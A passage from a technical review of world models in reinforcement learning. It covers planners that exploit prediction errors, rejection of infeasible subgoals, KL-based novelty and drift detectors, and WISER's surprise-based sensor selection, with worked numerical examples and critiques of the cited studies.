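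Searching for longer eventually made the plans worse. Tian and colleagues carried out the best plan after each round of search on 148 Wall problems. The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, even though the model's predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking. The planner solved 122 of the problems at some point, but its final plan failed on 64 of those. In one example, the model predicted that the agent would reach the goal, but in the simulator the agent ended up on the wrong side of the wall.

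Measures based on the predicted states did little better than chance at separating failed plans from successful ones, with an AUC of at most 0.56. For all but one of the failed plans on Wall, the predicted final state was as close to the training data as a real frame. As with the simulated car that jumped to a safe place, the predicted final state is ordinary, but the actions don't lead to it.

In *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, Jing and Boularias (2025) added a novelty detector to DINO-WM to keep imagined trajectories close to the training data, and found that the agent then needed less data. But such a detector has little evidence of a problem when every predicted state resembles the training data.

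Tian and colleagues instead checked whether each plan's actions matched its predicted states. One DINO-WM prediction covers a block of five actions, and different blocks can lead to the same place. For example, moving 1 unit and then 3 has the same effect as moving 2 units twice. They therefore trained a small network to estimate only the sum of the five actions from the states before and after the block. For a plan with $H$ blocks, the mismatch is

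$$r = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \lVert g(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t)\rVert^2$$

where $g$ is the estimated sum and $s(a_t)$ is the planned one. If a block asks for 10 units of movement but the predicted states look like the result of 6, it contributes 16 to the sum. The planner adds a weighted version of $r$ to its usual cost.

This check raised the success rate after 30 rounds from 39% to 76%, while penalising ensemble disagreement raised it to 61%. The gain is compatible with the chance-level result for MEND's inverse-dynamics model, because MEND tested predictions for recorded actions. A planner instead searches thousands of action sequences and favours those that look best because of the model's errors, including errors where the actions and predicted states don't match. The check also only has to change which plan ranks highest, so it doesn't need to classify each prediction correctly.

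Most failures on Wall came from an error in the training data. In the recorded frames, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored position changed by only one. The model learned both rates, so the picture and the position in its latent state could put the agent in different places. After Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, success rose to 82% without the check.

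Bad labels are only part of the explanation. In 7 of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner tested, the final plan failed on at least 14% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) gives the more general reason that a cost based only on distance to the goal doesn't require the actions or predicted states to resemble the training data.

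Replanning also recovers much of the lost performance. On Wall, when the agent could make a second plan and each search stopped after 10 rounds, the ordinary planner succeeded in 88% of problems and the planner with the check succeeded in 89%. The check did not significantly help planners that rarely lost solved problems, and in one of them success fell from 67% to 52%.

### Subgoals that can't be reached

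Some planners use a model to generate intermediate states, called subgoals, and then search for actions that reach them. This makes long tasks easier to plan, but an impossible subgoal can make a plan look much shorter than any that would work.

In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024) studied impossible predicted states in a grid game. An agent has to collect a sword and a shield, avoid lava and then defeat a monster. It can't drop either item. They call any state that a planner's model proposes a "target", and distinguish three classes of target.

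| Class | Example | Reachable? |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | The agent beside a shield it hasn't collected | Yes |
| Permanently infeasible | A map with no agent | Never |
| Temporarily infeasible | The sword back on the ground after the agent took it | Not from the current state |

A temporarily infeasible target is hard to recognise because it can be an exact copy of a state from the training data. Whether the agent can reach it depends on what the agent has already done, so looking at the target alone isn't enough.

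The proposed remedy is an evaluator, a network that receives the current state and a target and estimates how many steps the agent will need. After each real move from $s$ to $s'$, training updates the estimate for target $g$ using

$$D(s,g) \leftarrow 1 + D(s',g)$$

The value of $D(s',g)$ is zero if the move reached the target, and infinite if the episode ended without reaching it. In the small maze, suppose the target is cell 3 and the agent follows the shortest route. The estimate becomes 1 for cell 6, then 2 for cell 5 and 3 for cell 2. If the target is inside a wall, no move makes the value zero, so the updates keep raising the estimate. The actual evaluator outputs probabilities for different numbers of steps, up to a limit of 16. The planner can then reject a target that the agent is unlikely to reach in the time allowed.

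The evaluator needs training examples of targets that the agent doesn't reach. Training for such networks commonly pairs two states from the same recorded episode and treats one as the target. These pairs include no maps without an agent and few cases of a sword returning to the ground. Zhao and colleagues therefore took half of the targets from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes of the same task, and a quarter from the model that proposes subgoals. Targets from other episodes helped most with temporarily infeasible states, while the model's own proposals helped most with permanently infeasible ones.

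They added the evaluator to two planners that use subgoals, Skipper and LEAP. Both chose infeasible subgoals less often and did better on new maps, including maps with more lava than those used in training. About 3% of the targets proposed to Skipper were permanently infeasible and 5% temporarily infeasible. Even low rates matter for LEAP, because it builds a chain of subgoals and one infeasible subgoal can make the whole chain fail. If 8% of targets were infeasible and LEAP picked three at random, 22% of its chains would contain at least one. The real share could be higher, because planners tend to select subgoals that seem to offer a shortcut.

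The evaluator also improved Dyna, an older method that trains an agent on single imagined transitions. The agent's value estimates became more accurate when the evaluator discarded transitions whose imagined state had an estimated chance below 5% of being reached in one step.

In his thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao (2025) distinguishes hallucinations, which are false beliefs that a system generates, from delusions, which are false beliefs that it can't reject. In these terms, the evaluator leaves the model's hallucinations in place but is meant to keep them from becoming delusions.

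It is much less clear that this works for a large learned world model. When Zhao and colleagues added the evaluator to DreamerV2, it made almost no difference on Atari after 100,000 steps. They suspect the latent states were still changing too much in such short training, but they lacked the computing power for a longer test. The evaluator also depends on detecting when the agent has reached a target. In the grid game, checking whether two states are identical is enough. DreamerV2's latent states almost never repeat exactly, so Zhao and colleagues had to choose a similarity measure and a threshold. A poor choice could make a reachable target look impossible.

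### Keeping the search near real behaviour

More recent planners are designed to avoid proposing bad subgoals. In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) added a second level of planning to LeWorldModel. The upper level searches over macro-actions, each a short vector that summarises a sequence of ordinary actions, and passes the first predicted state to the lower level as a subgoal. The table gives success rates on PushT when the goal was 50 steps away.

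| Planner | Success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary LeWorldModel | 52.7% |
| Two levels, unrestricted search | 38.7% |
| Two levels, search near recorded macro-actions | 48.7% |
| The same, keeping one sequence of subgoals | 64.0% |
| Subgoals taken from the real future | 73.3% |

The lower level could usually reach real future states, so most of the difficulty came from the proposed subgoals. With macro-actions from real recordings, the prediction error was 0.081 for the first subgoal and 0.216 for the second. With macro-actions chosen by the unrestricted planner, the errors were 0.347 and 0.011. The planner had found a sequence that passed through a poor intermediate state but appeared to end almost exactly where it should.

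Restricting the search made the subgoals sharper and easier to reach. However, planning at two levels beat the ordinary planner at this distance only when the agent also kept to one sequence of subgoals. At 75 steps, keeping to one sequence was worse than replanning. Caselli and colleagues chose the best settings for each planner and distance using the same success rates they report, so some of the differences may be overstated.

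*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) also limits the search to the range of macro-actions that occurred in training. Applied to DINO-WM on PushT, two-level planning raised the success rate from 17% to 61% when the goal was 75 steps away. We can't attribute the whole gain to this limit, because the upper level also makes fewer predictions in a row and searches a smaller space. In *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (2026), the planner similarly searches over the random noise that a diffusion network turns into subgoals, and stays within the distribution of that noise.

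These limits make strange subgoals less common, but they can't rule out a familiar state that the agent can no longer reach, such as one where the sword is back on the ground. The latent space contains codes for impossible states, and nothing marks them as impossible. For example, DINO-WM's predictor will take a grid with an agent inside a wall as its next input and continue the rollout.

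## Detecting that the environment has changed

A novelty is a lasting change in an agent's environment. An agent that keeps following its old policy after a novelty may fail or do damage, so researchers build detectors that raise an alarm when observations stop matching a world model's predictions. The main difficulty is deciding how large a mismatch justifies an alarm. Zollicoffer and colleagues compute this threshold from the world model. Their detector catches many abrupt, visible changes almost immediately and rarely raises false alarms, but it can miss changes in physics and reacts to parts of an unchanged environment that the agent never explored.

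### Choosing a threshold

The simplest detector raises an alarm when surprise exceeds a fixed threshold. Suppose a household robot's Bayesian surprise normally stays below 2 nats, with peaks of 5 when the cat runs past. Replacing a hinged door with a sliding one might raise surprise to 20 nats, while a stiff hinge might raise it only to 3. A threshold of 10 nats would detect the new door but miss the stiff hinge, and lowering it to 2.5 would detect both but cause frequent false alarms when the cat runs past.

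The best threshold therefore depends on which changes will occur. Zollicoffer and colleagues argue that setting one requires at least implicit knowledge of those changes, which contradicts the assumption that nobody could anticipate them. When they added lava around the goal in a small grid world, the reconstruction errors before and after the change overlapped so much that no threshold appeared to separate them, even in hindsight.

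The argument is slightly too strong, because an engineer can fix the false-alarm rate without knowing the future, by recording surprise in the unchanged environment and setting the threshold at its 99th percentile. The engineer still won't know how many changes the detector will miss, but that is true of every other method too. A better objection is that a fixed threshold ignores the situation. An amount of surprise that is normal when the robot opens a drawer for the first time would be suspicious in an empty corridor.

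### A limit computed with an empty memory

Zollicoffer and colleagues built their detector on DreamerV2, whose prior and posterior work like DreamerV3's. For each real frame, they compute four distributions over the random latent, using an empty vector $h_0$ whenever they want to remove the memory.

| Distribution | Memory | Frame |
|---|---|---|
| $q = p(z \mid h, x)$, the usual posterior | Yes | Yes |
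| $p = p(z \mid h)$, the usual prior | Yes | No |
| $q_0 = p(z \mid h_0, x)$ | Empty | Yes |
| $p_0 = p(z \mid h_0)$ | Empty | No |

The posterior $q$ uses the most information, so it serves as the reference for the other three. The cross-entropy $H(q, r) = -\sum_z q(z) \ln r(z)$ measures how badly another distribution $r$ predicts it. The difference $H(q,p_0) - H(q,q_0)$ is therefore the improvement that the frame brings when there is no memory. Cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of $q$, and the entropy cancels in the subtraction:

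$$H(q,p_0) - H(q,q_0) = D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0) - D_{KL}(q\,\|\,q_0)$$

A trained model's memory should already predict much of what the frame will show. The frame should then add less information than it would to an empty memory, which gives the test:

$$D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \;\le\; D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0) - D_{KL}(q\,\|\,q_0)$$

The left side is the Bayesian surprise, and the detector raises an alarm when it exceeds the right side. Moving the last term to the left shows that there is no alarm as long as the divergence from removing the frame plus the divergence from removing the memory is no greater than the divergence from removing both. If the right side is negative, the detector always raises an alarm, because a KL divergence can't be negative. This happens when the frame alone predicts the posterior worse than no input does.

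Suppose an agent turns a key in a locked door, and one component of the latent represents whether the door is open or closed. The right key normally opens the door, but after the environment changes, the door stays closed even with that key.

| | Normal: door opens | Novel: door stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "open" under $q$ | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Under $p$ | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Under $q_0$ | 0.97 | 0.03 |
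| Under $p_0$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Surprise, $D_{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p)$ | 0.025 | 2.910 |
| $D_{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p_0)$ | 0.637 | 0.637 |
| $D_{KL}(q\,\Vert\,q_0)$ | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Limit | 0.628 | 0.628 |
| Alarm | No | Yes |

For a single component and a clear frame, the test raises an alarm when the memory gave the actual outcome a lower probability than an empty memory would have.

This can also happen when nothing has changed. For example, the key goes missing once in 1,000 visits. If an empty memory gives "gone" a probability of 0.1, a missing key causes 6.9 nats of surprise, above the limit of about 2.3, even though the house is following its usual rules.

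The other components of the latent may prevent that alarm, because the divergences are summed over components and each component that the memory predicts well raises the limit more than the surprise. Suppose four more components describe walls and objects, with the same numbers as the normal door. The total surprise in the novel case is then 3.01 nats and the limit is 3.14, so the broken door causes no alarm. DreamerV2's latent has 32 components. The margin added by well-predicted components probably helps keep false alarms rare, but it also means that a small change can go undetected in an otherwise familiar frame.

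The theoretical support for the inequality is limited. The formal argument assumes that training has reduced the surprise to zero, and even then shows only that the right side isn't negative if the frame provides useful information on average. Unlike ordinary distances, KL divergences also don't obey the triangle inequality, so the inequality used in the test can fail even when nothing new has appeared. Zollicoffer and colleagues call it a useful approximation and offer no strict guarantee.

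They do provide evidence from training. Early on, DreamerV2 relied mostly on the current frame, and the test flagged every observation as novel. As the model learned to use its memory, surprise fell and the limit rose above it. In their training plots for unchanged Atari environments, the average limit stayed above the average surprise.

### Results for 41 changes

Zollicoffer and colleagues trained agents in four Atari games, four simulated control tasks and a MiniGrid world where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They then changed the environments in 41 ways and recorded 300 episodes of each changed environment without retraining the agents.

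They compared the KL bound with two other detectors. The older one, RIQN, which Danesh and Fern introduced in 2021, doesn't need a world model for planning. It uses an ensemble of recurrent networks, here five, trained on a million normal transitions. The networks predict a distribution for each feature of the next observation, and the anomaly score $e_t$ is the average distance between their samples and the value that arrives. For each feature, a procedure called CUSUM then keeps a running total:

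$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + e_t - \Delta)$$

An alarm follows when $C_t$ exceeds a threshold $\lambda$. With $\Delta = 1$ and $\lambda = 3$, for example, a single score of 3 raises the total to 2, which falls back to zero if the next scores are zero. Four consecutive scores of 2 give totals of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the fourth triggers the alarm. CUSUM can therefore avoid an alarm for a brief glitch, but it responds more slowly to a lasting change. The KL bound is applied to each frame separately, so one bad frame can trigger an alarm. Such an alarm doesn't establish that a change is lasting, although Zollicoffer and colleagues define a novelty as a lasting change.

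The second comparison, PP-Mare, is their own reconstruction-based detector. It decodes one sample from the prior and one from the posterior into images, and raises an alarm if their average pixel difference exceeds a threshold. Like the KL bound, it fails if the encoder represents a strange frame as an expected one.

PP-Mare and RIQN needed different thresholds in different environments, with tuned values ranging from 0.5 to 7 for PP-Mare and from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-1}$ for RIQN. This supports the complaint about fixed thresholds, at least for scores that aren't rescaled to a common unit.

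The KL bound had a false-positive rate of at most 1% in every unchanged environment. RIQN averaged 31% in Atari and 28% in the control tasks, and reached 52% in MiniGrid. PP-Mare usually stayed at or below 1%, but its rate was 3% in MiniGrid and 4% in the game Boxing.

The next table gives the average delay, in time steps, between the moment a change first became observable and the alarm. The AUC column shows how well the surprise score alone separates changed from normal observations.

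| Change | KL bound, delay | Surprise, AUC | PP-Mare, delay | RIQN, delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid: random teleportation | ≤ 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 6.3 |
| Freeway: invisible cars | ≤ 0.01 | ≥ 0.99 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Kangaroo: monkeys removed | 0.96 | ≥ 0.99 | 41 | 93 |
| Boxing: one arm disabled | 53 | 0.71 | 23 | 348 |
| Seaquest: gravity grows | 46 | 0.95 | 24 | 157 |
| Cartpole: mild image noise | 24 | 0.85 | 61 | 3.7 |
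| Walker: large rise in friction | 5.9 | ≥ 0.99 | 2.0 | 14 |
| Quadruped: small rise in damping | 90 | 0.51 | 49 | 94 |
| Quadruped: larger rise in damping | 113 | 0.51 | 53 | 103 |

The bound immediately detected teleportation and most of the abrupt changes in Atari. It was slower when gravity grew gradually and when a boxer lost the use of an arm. It nearly failed when increased damping made a four-legged robot's joints harder to move. Damping changes how quickly a leg swings, but each frame may still show an ordinary pose close to the one the model predicted. Some physical changes are easier to detect, and in the Walker task surprise was a very good indicator of both levels of extra friction.

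The AUC doesn't evaluate the bound, because it uses only the left side of the inequality. With growing gravity, the AUC was 0.95 but the alarm took 46 steps, so a score can separate the two environments well overall and still take a long time to exceed its limit.

The delays should also be compared with those of random alarms. If the 1% false-positive rate applies to each step, which Zollicoffer and colleagues don't specify, the first random alarm would come after 100 steps on average. The 90 and 113 steps for the Quadruped are about that long, so those alarms may have little to do with the damping. RIQN's fast response in Cartpole has a similar explanation, because its false-positive rate there was as high as 68%. The paper also doesn't measure what share of changed episodes ended without any alarm.

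A false-alarm rate of 1% per step would be a nuisance in practice. If errors are independent, a detector at that limit would raise at least one false alarm in 63% of 100-step periods. The result is much more impressive if the rate applies to whole episodes.

PP-Mare often detected the harder changes sooner than the bound did, but Zollicoffer and colleagues had tuned its threshold to do well in these experiments. A deployed detector can't be tuned this way, because the changes it must detect haven't happened yet. The bound needed no tuning, and it ran about 500 times faster than RIQN in Atari and 1,300 times faster in the control tasks.

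### Detectors for transformer and diffusion models

The bound requires a prior and a posterior over the same latent. IRIS, a world model that uses a transformer to predict each frame as a series of discrete tokens, has no exact equivalent of DreamerV2's four distributions. Zollicoffer and colleagues approximated them by switching off the transformer's cache of earlier steps to imitate an empty memory, and by replacing the real frame with zeros where the bound requires a distribution computed without the frame.

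IRIS's results were weaker in the Atari game Freeway. False positives stayed at or below 1%, but the AUC fell from at least 0.99 with DreamerV2 to 0.77 for invisible cars, and from 0.985 to 0.68 for frozen cars. The average delay in detecting frozen cars rose from almost zero to 13 steps. Zollicoffer and colleagues attribute the weaker results to IRIS's limited experience of some Freeway states. The improvised distributions may be another cause, and results from one game aren't enough to separate the two.

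The KL bound doesn't apply to DIAMOND, which has no prior and posterior to compare. Zollicoffer and colleagues instead used a version of PP-Mare, which detected all three Freeway changes at once, with AUCs of about 0.98. That version still needs a threshold, which the bound was meant to avoid. Freeway may also be an easy case, since each change affects every car.

### The unexplored back of a door

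An agent learns its world model from its own experience, and that experience is narrow when the policy is good. In the MiniGrid task, the agent always started on the left, went through the door and reached the goal on the right. It had no reason to turn around afterwards, so the model rarely trained on the back of the door.

Zollicoffer and colleagues then disabled the goal and counted only transitions involving this fake goal as real novelties. The agent now had time to look back, and the KL bound flagged the view of the door from behind, although the door had not changed. They suspect the empty-looking space beyond the open doorway caused the surprise.

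| Detector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| KL bound | 0.49 |
| PP-Mare | 0.46 |
| RIQN | 0.21 |
| KL bound, after training from both sides | 0.91 |

When they trained the agent from both sides of the map, the back of the door became familiar and the accuracy of the bound rose to 0.91. This is good evidence that gaps in exploration caused most of the errors. The improvement probably overstates how much broader exploration would help elsewhere, because starting on the right provides exactly the views that had caused the false alarms. Accuracy is also hard to interpret without knowing how common the real novelties were. If a third of the transitions involved the fake goal, a detector that never raised an alarm would score 0.67.

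The bound therefore measures whether an observation is unfamiliar to the model. Surprise is high both when the environment has changed and when the agent reaches a place it skipped in training. The difference may not matter much for an emergency stop, since the policy is untested either way, but it matters to an engineer deciding whether old experience has become misleading. A record of where the agent has been could help tell the two apart, because a surprising view of a place it knows well is better evidence of change than a surprising view of a new place.

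The policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the available actions, is not a reliable second sign that the environment has changed. Zollicoffer and colleagues found that it is only weakly related to the world model's surprise. An agent can therefore put most of its probability on one action at the step where its world model's surprise is highest.

### Comparing predictions 16 steps ahead

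The KL bound checks one step at a time. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* instead has DreamerV3 imagine 16 steps, with the actor choosing the imagined actions, and averages the absolute differences between the imagined and actual steps. A longer comparison might help detect subtle physical changes, such as a change in damping. If a model gets a leg's acceleration slightly wrong at every step, the error in the leg's position grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so after 16 steps it is over 100 times as large as after one.

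Ordinary prediction errors grow as well, and the imagined actions may differ from the real ones. Averaging also delays the signal, because the first comparison completed after a change covers 15 steps from before the change and only one from after it. No experiment has yet compared the two methods on the same changes.

The paper's examples use robots that mostly observe numbers such as joint positions. They show that the method is promising but has difficulty with thresholds. In one example, a simulated figure had learned to walk under normal gravity. When gravity rose by 50% after 500 steps, the figure fell to its knees and kept tripping as it tried to get up. The smoothed prediction error, which had been at most about 2, rose with each fall. The reward error also rose because the model kept predicting the rewards of normal walking.

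In another example, a robot arm was holding a ball at a target location when the gear ratio of its elbow suddenly tripled, so the elbow turned further than the controller intended. The smoothed error rose from about 0.4 to 1.0. But earlier in the same episode, while the undamaged arm was finding and lifting the ball, the error peaked at about 1.5. Any fixed threshold low enough to detect the damage would also have raised an alarm during the normal lift. A threshold that depended on the phase of the task could have distinguished the damage from the lift.

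The method also reacts to one-off events. In a real flight test, someone hit a 600-gram quadcopter with a broomstick. The prediction error peaked clearly, then returned to its previous level once the quadcopter had regained its balance. With the damaged elbow, the error stayed high. A lasting error therefore suggests that the environment has changed, but waiting to see whether it lasts delays the response.

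In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, some changes were indistinguishable from noise in the average error but visible in single variables. For instance, the elbow's rotational speed deviated far more than the wrist's. Monitoring variables separately would make such faults easier to find but would also create more chances of a false alarm. The paper assumes a suitable threshold exists and gives no false-alarm rates, so its method can't be ranked against the KL bound. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) uses DreamerV3's prediction errors to trigger retraining automatically, so a false alarm would cause unnecessary retraining, not just a brief stop.

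### Slow drift and models that adapt

Most of these tests change the environment suddenly. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, studied gradual drift in four simulated walking and running robots. A simple feed-forward network predicted the next sensor readings, and three types of detector monitored its prediction error. After 300 normal steps, Hong added an error of $\varepsilon t$ to the velocity readings, where $t$ is the number of steps since the drift began.

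Detection rates rose sharply from almost 0% to almost 100% as the drift got faster. For the running cheetah, this rise came at a drift between 0.0003 and 0.004 per step, depending on the detector's settings. Larger networks predicted more accurately but were no better at detecting slow drift. Hong's explanation is that the detector divides a network's errors by their normal variation, and both are smaller in a more accurate network.

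Detectors also raised false alarms in the two-legged Walker, in 12% to 44% of episodes with practically no drift. In the one-legged Hopper, they were too slow. They needed about 50 steps of data, but at a drift of 0.05 per step the Hopper fell after 25 steps on average, before any detector responded. About half of the Hopper episodes ended in a fall even with almost no drift, so drift did not cause every fall.

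Hong also added errors that rose and fell in a slow wave, and no detector detected them at any strength tested. The proposed explanation is that positive and negative errors cancel over each cycle. This explanation is incomplete, because one detector used individual squared errors, which are never negative. A slow wave also shifts successive readings by nearly the same amount. At the largest setting, the shift changed by at most 0.03 from one step to the next, so the network could still predict one wrong reading from another.

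The waves were also small. They never moved the readings by more than 0.5, whereas steady drift at the cheetah's detection threshold moved them by 0.2 to 2.8 by the end of the episode. Larger and faster waves would better test the claim that periodic drift is undetectable in principle. The network in these experiments had no memory, so a recurrent model such as DreamerV3 might respond differently.

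Memory could make lasting changes harder to detect. A recurrent model may infer from recent frames that a robot has become heavier, and then predict its movements accurately again. Surprise would fall even though the robot was still heavier.

Some recent detectors change what they compare observations with. Ikram, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Anomaly Detection with a Latent Linear Prior*, use a linear prior in the latent space. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) describes a world model that keeps an estimate of the robot's current dynamics but checks for anomalies by predicting the next state from its estimate for normal dynamics. This makes the prediction error more sensitive to a change in dynamics, because the adapted estimate can't hide the change.

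*Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* also divides each prediction error by the model's predicted standard deviation. An error of 2 stays 2 if that standard deviation is 1, but becomes 20 if it is 0.1. The detector compares the scaled error with errors from normal reference runs, and separately compares the estimated dynamics with their normal values. The second comparison could keep an alarm active after the model has adapted and predicts accurately again.

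## Faulty sensors and the choice to ignore an observation

A surprising observation may come from a failed sensor rather than a change in the world. The KL bound that Zollicoffer and colleagues proposed can flag the observation in either case, but the agent still has to choose its next action. Their later method WISER, from *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, discards data that seem wrong and lets the agent act on what is left, or on its own prediction. This helps when sensors fail, but with several sensors, WISER selects the ones that agree best with the prediction. It can therefore also discard an accurate reading of something unexpected, a mistake that most of the published tests couldn't reveal.

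### Selecting sensors by surprise

WISER uses DreamerV3 with an encoder that combines several inputs. In the driving simulator CARLA, these include a camera, a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) and several bird's-eye maps that the simulator draws to show different things, such as traffic signals or the planned route.

If the model had always received every input during training, a missing input would itself raise its surprise. Zollicoffer and colleagues therefore hide a random selection of inputs at each training step, from none to all but one. With three inputs, for example, they hide none, one or two with equal probability. *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (2026) argues that random hiding doesn't correct a network's reliance on one dominant sensor, and proposes hiding the dominant sensor instead.

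When the agent is running, WISER selects its inputs at every step:

1. It encodes each input alone, with the others set to zero, and computes the KL divergence between the resulting posterior and the prior.
2. It ranks the inputs by this surprise.
3. Starting from the full set, it removes the most surprising input and encodes the rest, then removes the next one, and so on.
4. Of all the latents it has computed, it gives the actor the one with the lowest surprise.

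With six inputs, the shortcut takes 12 encodings, while trying every combination would take 64. In three CARLA tasks, the shortcut usually scored about as well as the full search. As printed in the supplement, the procedure has no option to keep all the inputs, so it discards at least one even when nothing is broken.

### Results with failed sensors

Zollicoffer and colleagues tested three driving tasks in CARLA: obeying a stop sign, turning right and driving on a four-lane road. They corrupted up to five sensors with random noise, glare, jitter (random changes in brightness or contrast) or delay, and always left at least one sensor unaffected. They did not tell the agent which sensors had failed. Each data point covers 15,000 steps.

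As more sensors failed, the ordinary DreamerV3 agent's score often fell to around zero or below. WISER's score declined only slightly in most conditions and was the highest overall. With random noise, WISER did about as well as an agent trained on noisy images, without having trained on them. It also beat an agent that had trained with hidden inputs but could not choose which ones to hide during the test. This comparison is the best evidence that choosing which inputs to hide helps beyond the effect of the training.

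The guarantee of one working sensor makes the task easier than it seems. One of the bird's-eye maps contains everything about the scene that the simulator can draw, so a car that still has this map has lost very little information, but a real car has no such map.

All the agents, including WISER, did worse with delayed sensors. Zollicoffer and colleagues attribute this to delays disrupting the order of events. Another likely reason is that a delayed frame is a clean picture of the road from a few steps earlier. If the model predicts little change in the road, the old frame may match the prediction better than the current one would.

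The other tests used Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks where an agent earns a score for reaching goals and a separate penalty for unsafe contact. The agent had three overlapping camera views, and WISER again had the highest scores under corruption. Episodes end after 1,000 steps, so the 15,000 steps behind each data point amount to only about 15 full episodes, which is enough to measure an average score roughly but too few to measure how often a rare accident happens.

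### A pedestrian whom only the camera detects

Suppose a car has a camera, a lidar and a map. A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. The camera shows the pedestrian, the van partly blocks the lidar's view, and the map doesn't include pedestrians.

Before this frame, the model gave a pedestrian a probability of 0.01. Suppose that the camera's picture is 1,000 times as likely with a pedestrian there as without one, and that the lidar's empty reading is half as likely. An exact Bayesian would then reach these beliefs:

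| Sensors used | Probability of a pedestrian | Surprise (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Map | 0.01 | 0 |
| Lidar, with or without the map | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| All three | 0.83 | 3.40 |
| Camera | 0.91 | 3.89 |

The car should conclude that there is an 83% chance of a pedestrian. WISER's rule instead selects the map, which has the lowest surprise because it contains no information about pedestrians, so the car leaves the probability of a pedestrian at 1% and drives on.

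Agreement from a second sensor wouldn't help. If the lidar detected the pedestrian just as clearly, the two sensors together would raise the probability to 0.9999 and the surprise to 4.60 nats, while the map's surprise would still be zero. The rule compares each set of sensors with the prediction, so agreement between two sensors doesn't override the prediction.

The mistake can also persist, because the car's next memory depends on the selected latent, which represents an empty road. The model then predicts an empty road again, so the camera's next picture of the pedestrian is about as surprising as the first. In an unmodified DreamerV3, the first picture would enter the memory and make the second less surprising.

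A faulty camera that showed a pedestrian who wasn't there could produce the same numbers, and discarding the observation would then be right. No threshold on surprise can therefore distinguish a real pedestrian from a false one.

The example reflects a general property of Bayesian surprise. Under exact Bayesian inference, the average surprise that a sensor causes equals the information it provides about the state, so minimising surprise favours uninformative sensors even when every sensor is working. The outcome is less certain in a trained DreamerV3, because its posterior is only an approximation and the total surprise also covers the rest of the scene, where encoding the map alone might produce a worse match. Still, the published rule does not reward a set of sensors for being informative.

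An engineer can reduce the risk by marking the camera as a required sensor, an option that Zollicoffer and colleagues mention. But the agent would then have to use the camera even when it fails.

Another option is to discard a reading for one purpose only. *Markov Localization for Mobile Robots in Dynamic Environments* (2011) describes Rhino and Minerva, two museum guide robots that estimated their position by comparing distance readings with a fixed map. Visitors crowding around them made many readings shorter than the map predicted, so the robots filtered those readings out. The visitors were real, but detecting them didn't help the robots locate themselves. A robot can ignore such a reading when estimating its position and still use it to avoid a collision. WISER uses the same latent state for every purpose, so when it rejects the camera, the actor also loses the camera's information about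 the pedestrian.

The choice of sensor could also depend on how harmful a mistake would be. *Agentic LinkDreamer* (2026) describes a system for vehicles that share sensor data. When a shared view is missing, the system can rely on the vehicle's own sensors, reuse old data, use the world model's prediction or request an update. It chooses based on the prediction's uncertainty and the risk each option poses to perception. With a similar rule, the car could slow down for a possible pedestrian before it is clear whether the camera is right.

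### Rejecting a frame from a single sensor

An agent with one camera can't switch to another sensor. Zollicoffer and colleagues designed a second procedure for this case, which checks whether the frame looks normal:

1. The model encodes and decodes the frame with an empty memory, then averages the absolute pixel differences between the result and the original. If the error is below a threshold, the agent uses the frame.
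2. Otherwise, the model reconstructs the frame using its real memory, in the hope of removing the noise, and checks the reconstruction in the same way. If it passes, the agent uses the reconstruction.
3. If both checks fail, the agent rejects the frame and acts on the latent state that the model predicted. It continues in this way until a frame passes.

The threshold is five standard deviations above the average error in the normal environment. The first check uses an empty memory, so it doesn't depend on what the model predicted. A clear picture of a familiar-looking pedestrian should pass even if the model didn't predict one there, which is an important advantage over selecting sensors by how surprising their readings are.

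These checks can also cause the agent to miss an unfamiliar object. Suppose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and the normal error averages 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.004, which puts the threshold at 0.04. The training data contained no pedestrians, so the model reconstructs one as empty road, with an error of 0.5 per pixel. A distant pedestrian who covers 1% of the frame raises the average error to only about 0.025, so the frame passes the first check, although the encoder may have left the pedestrian out of the latent. A nearby pedestrian who covers 10% of the frame raises the average error to about 0.07, so the frame fails, and the model replaces it with its own reconstruction. If the reconstruction shows an ordinary empty road, it may well pass the second check, and the agent then accepts an image without the pedestrian. The tokenizer that redrew an unseen maze as a familiar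 one made a similar error.

While the agent rejects frames, its state can drift away from the real situation, as in any rollout without observations. When it accepts a frame again, the procedure resets the context, which Zollicoffer and colleagues describe in general terms as realigning the agent's state with the accepted frame. If the reset clears the agent's memory, the new frame can restore the car's position on the road, but not a cyclist who is now hidden behind a lorry. If the reset keeps too much of the predicted memory, the drift remains.

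A recurrent model can still work quite well when some sensor readings are missing. *From Pixels to Cooperation* (2025) trained two agents with an RSSM and then replaced one agent's audio with zeros in a random half of the steps. The success rate fell from 91.4% to 85.2%, whereas a version that just joined the inputs reached only 30.9%. But zeros are easier to handle than a false reading, because they contain no misleading information about where a target is.

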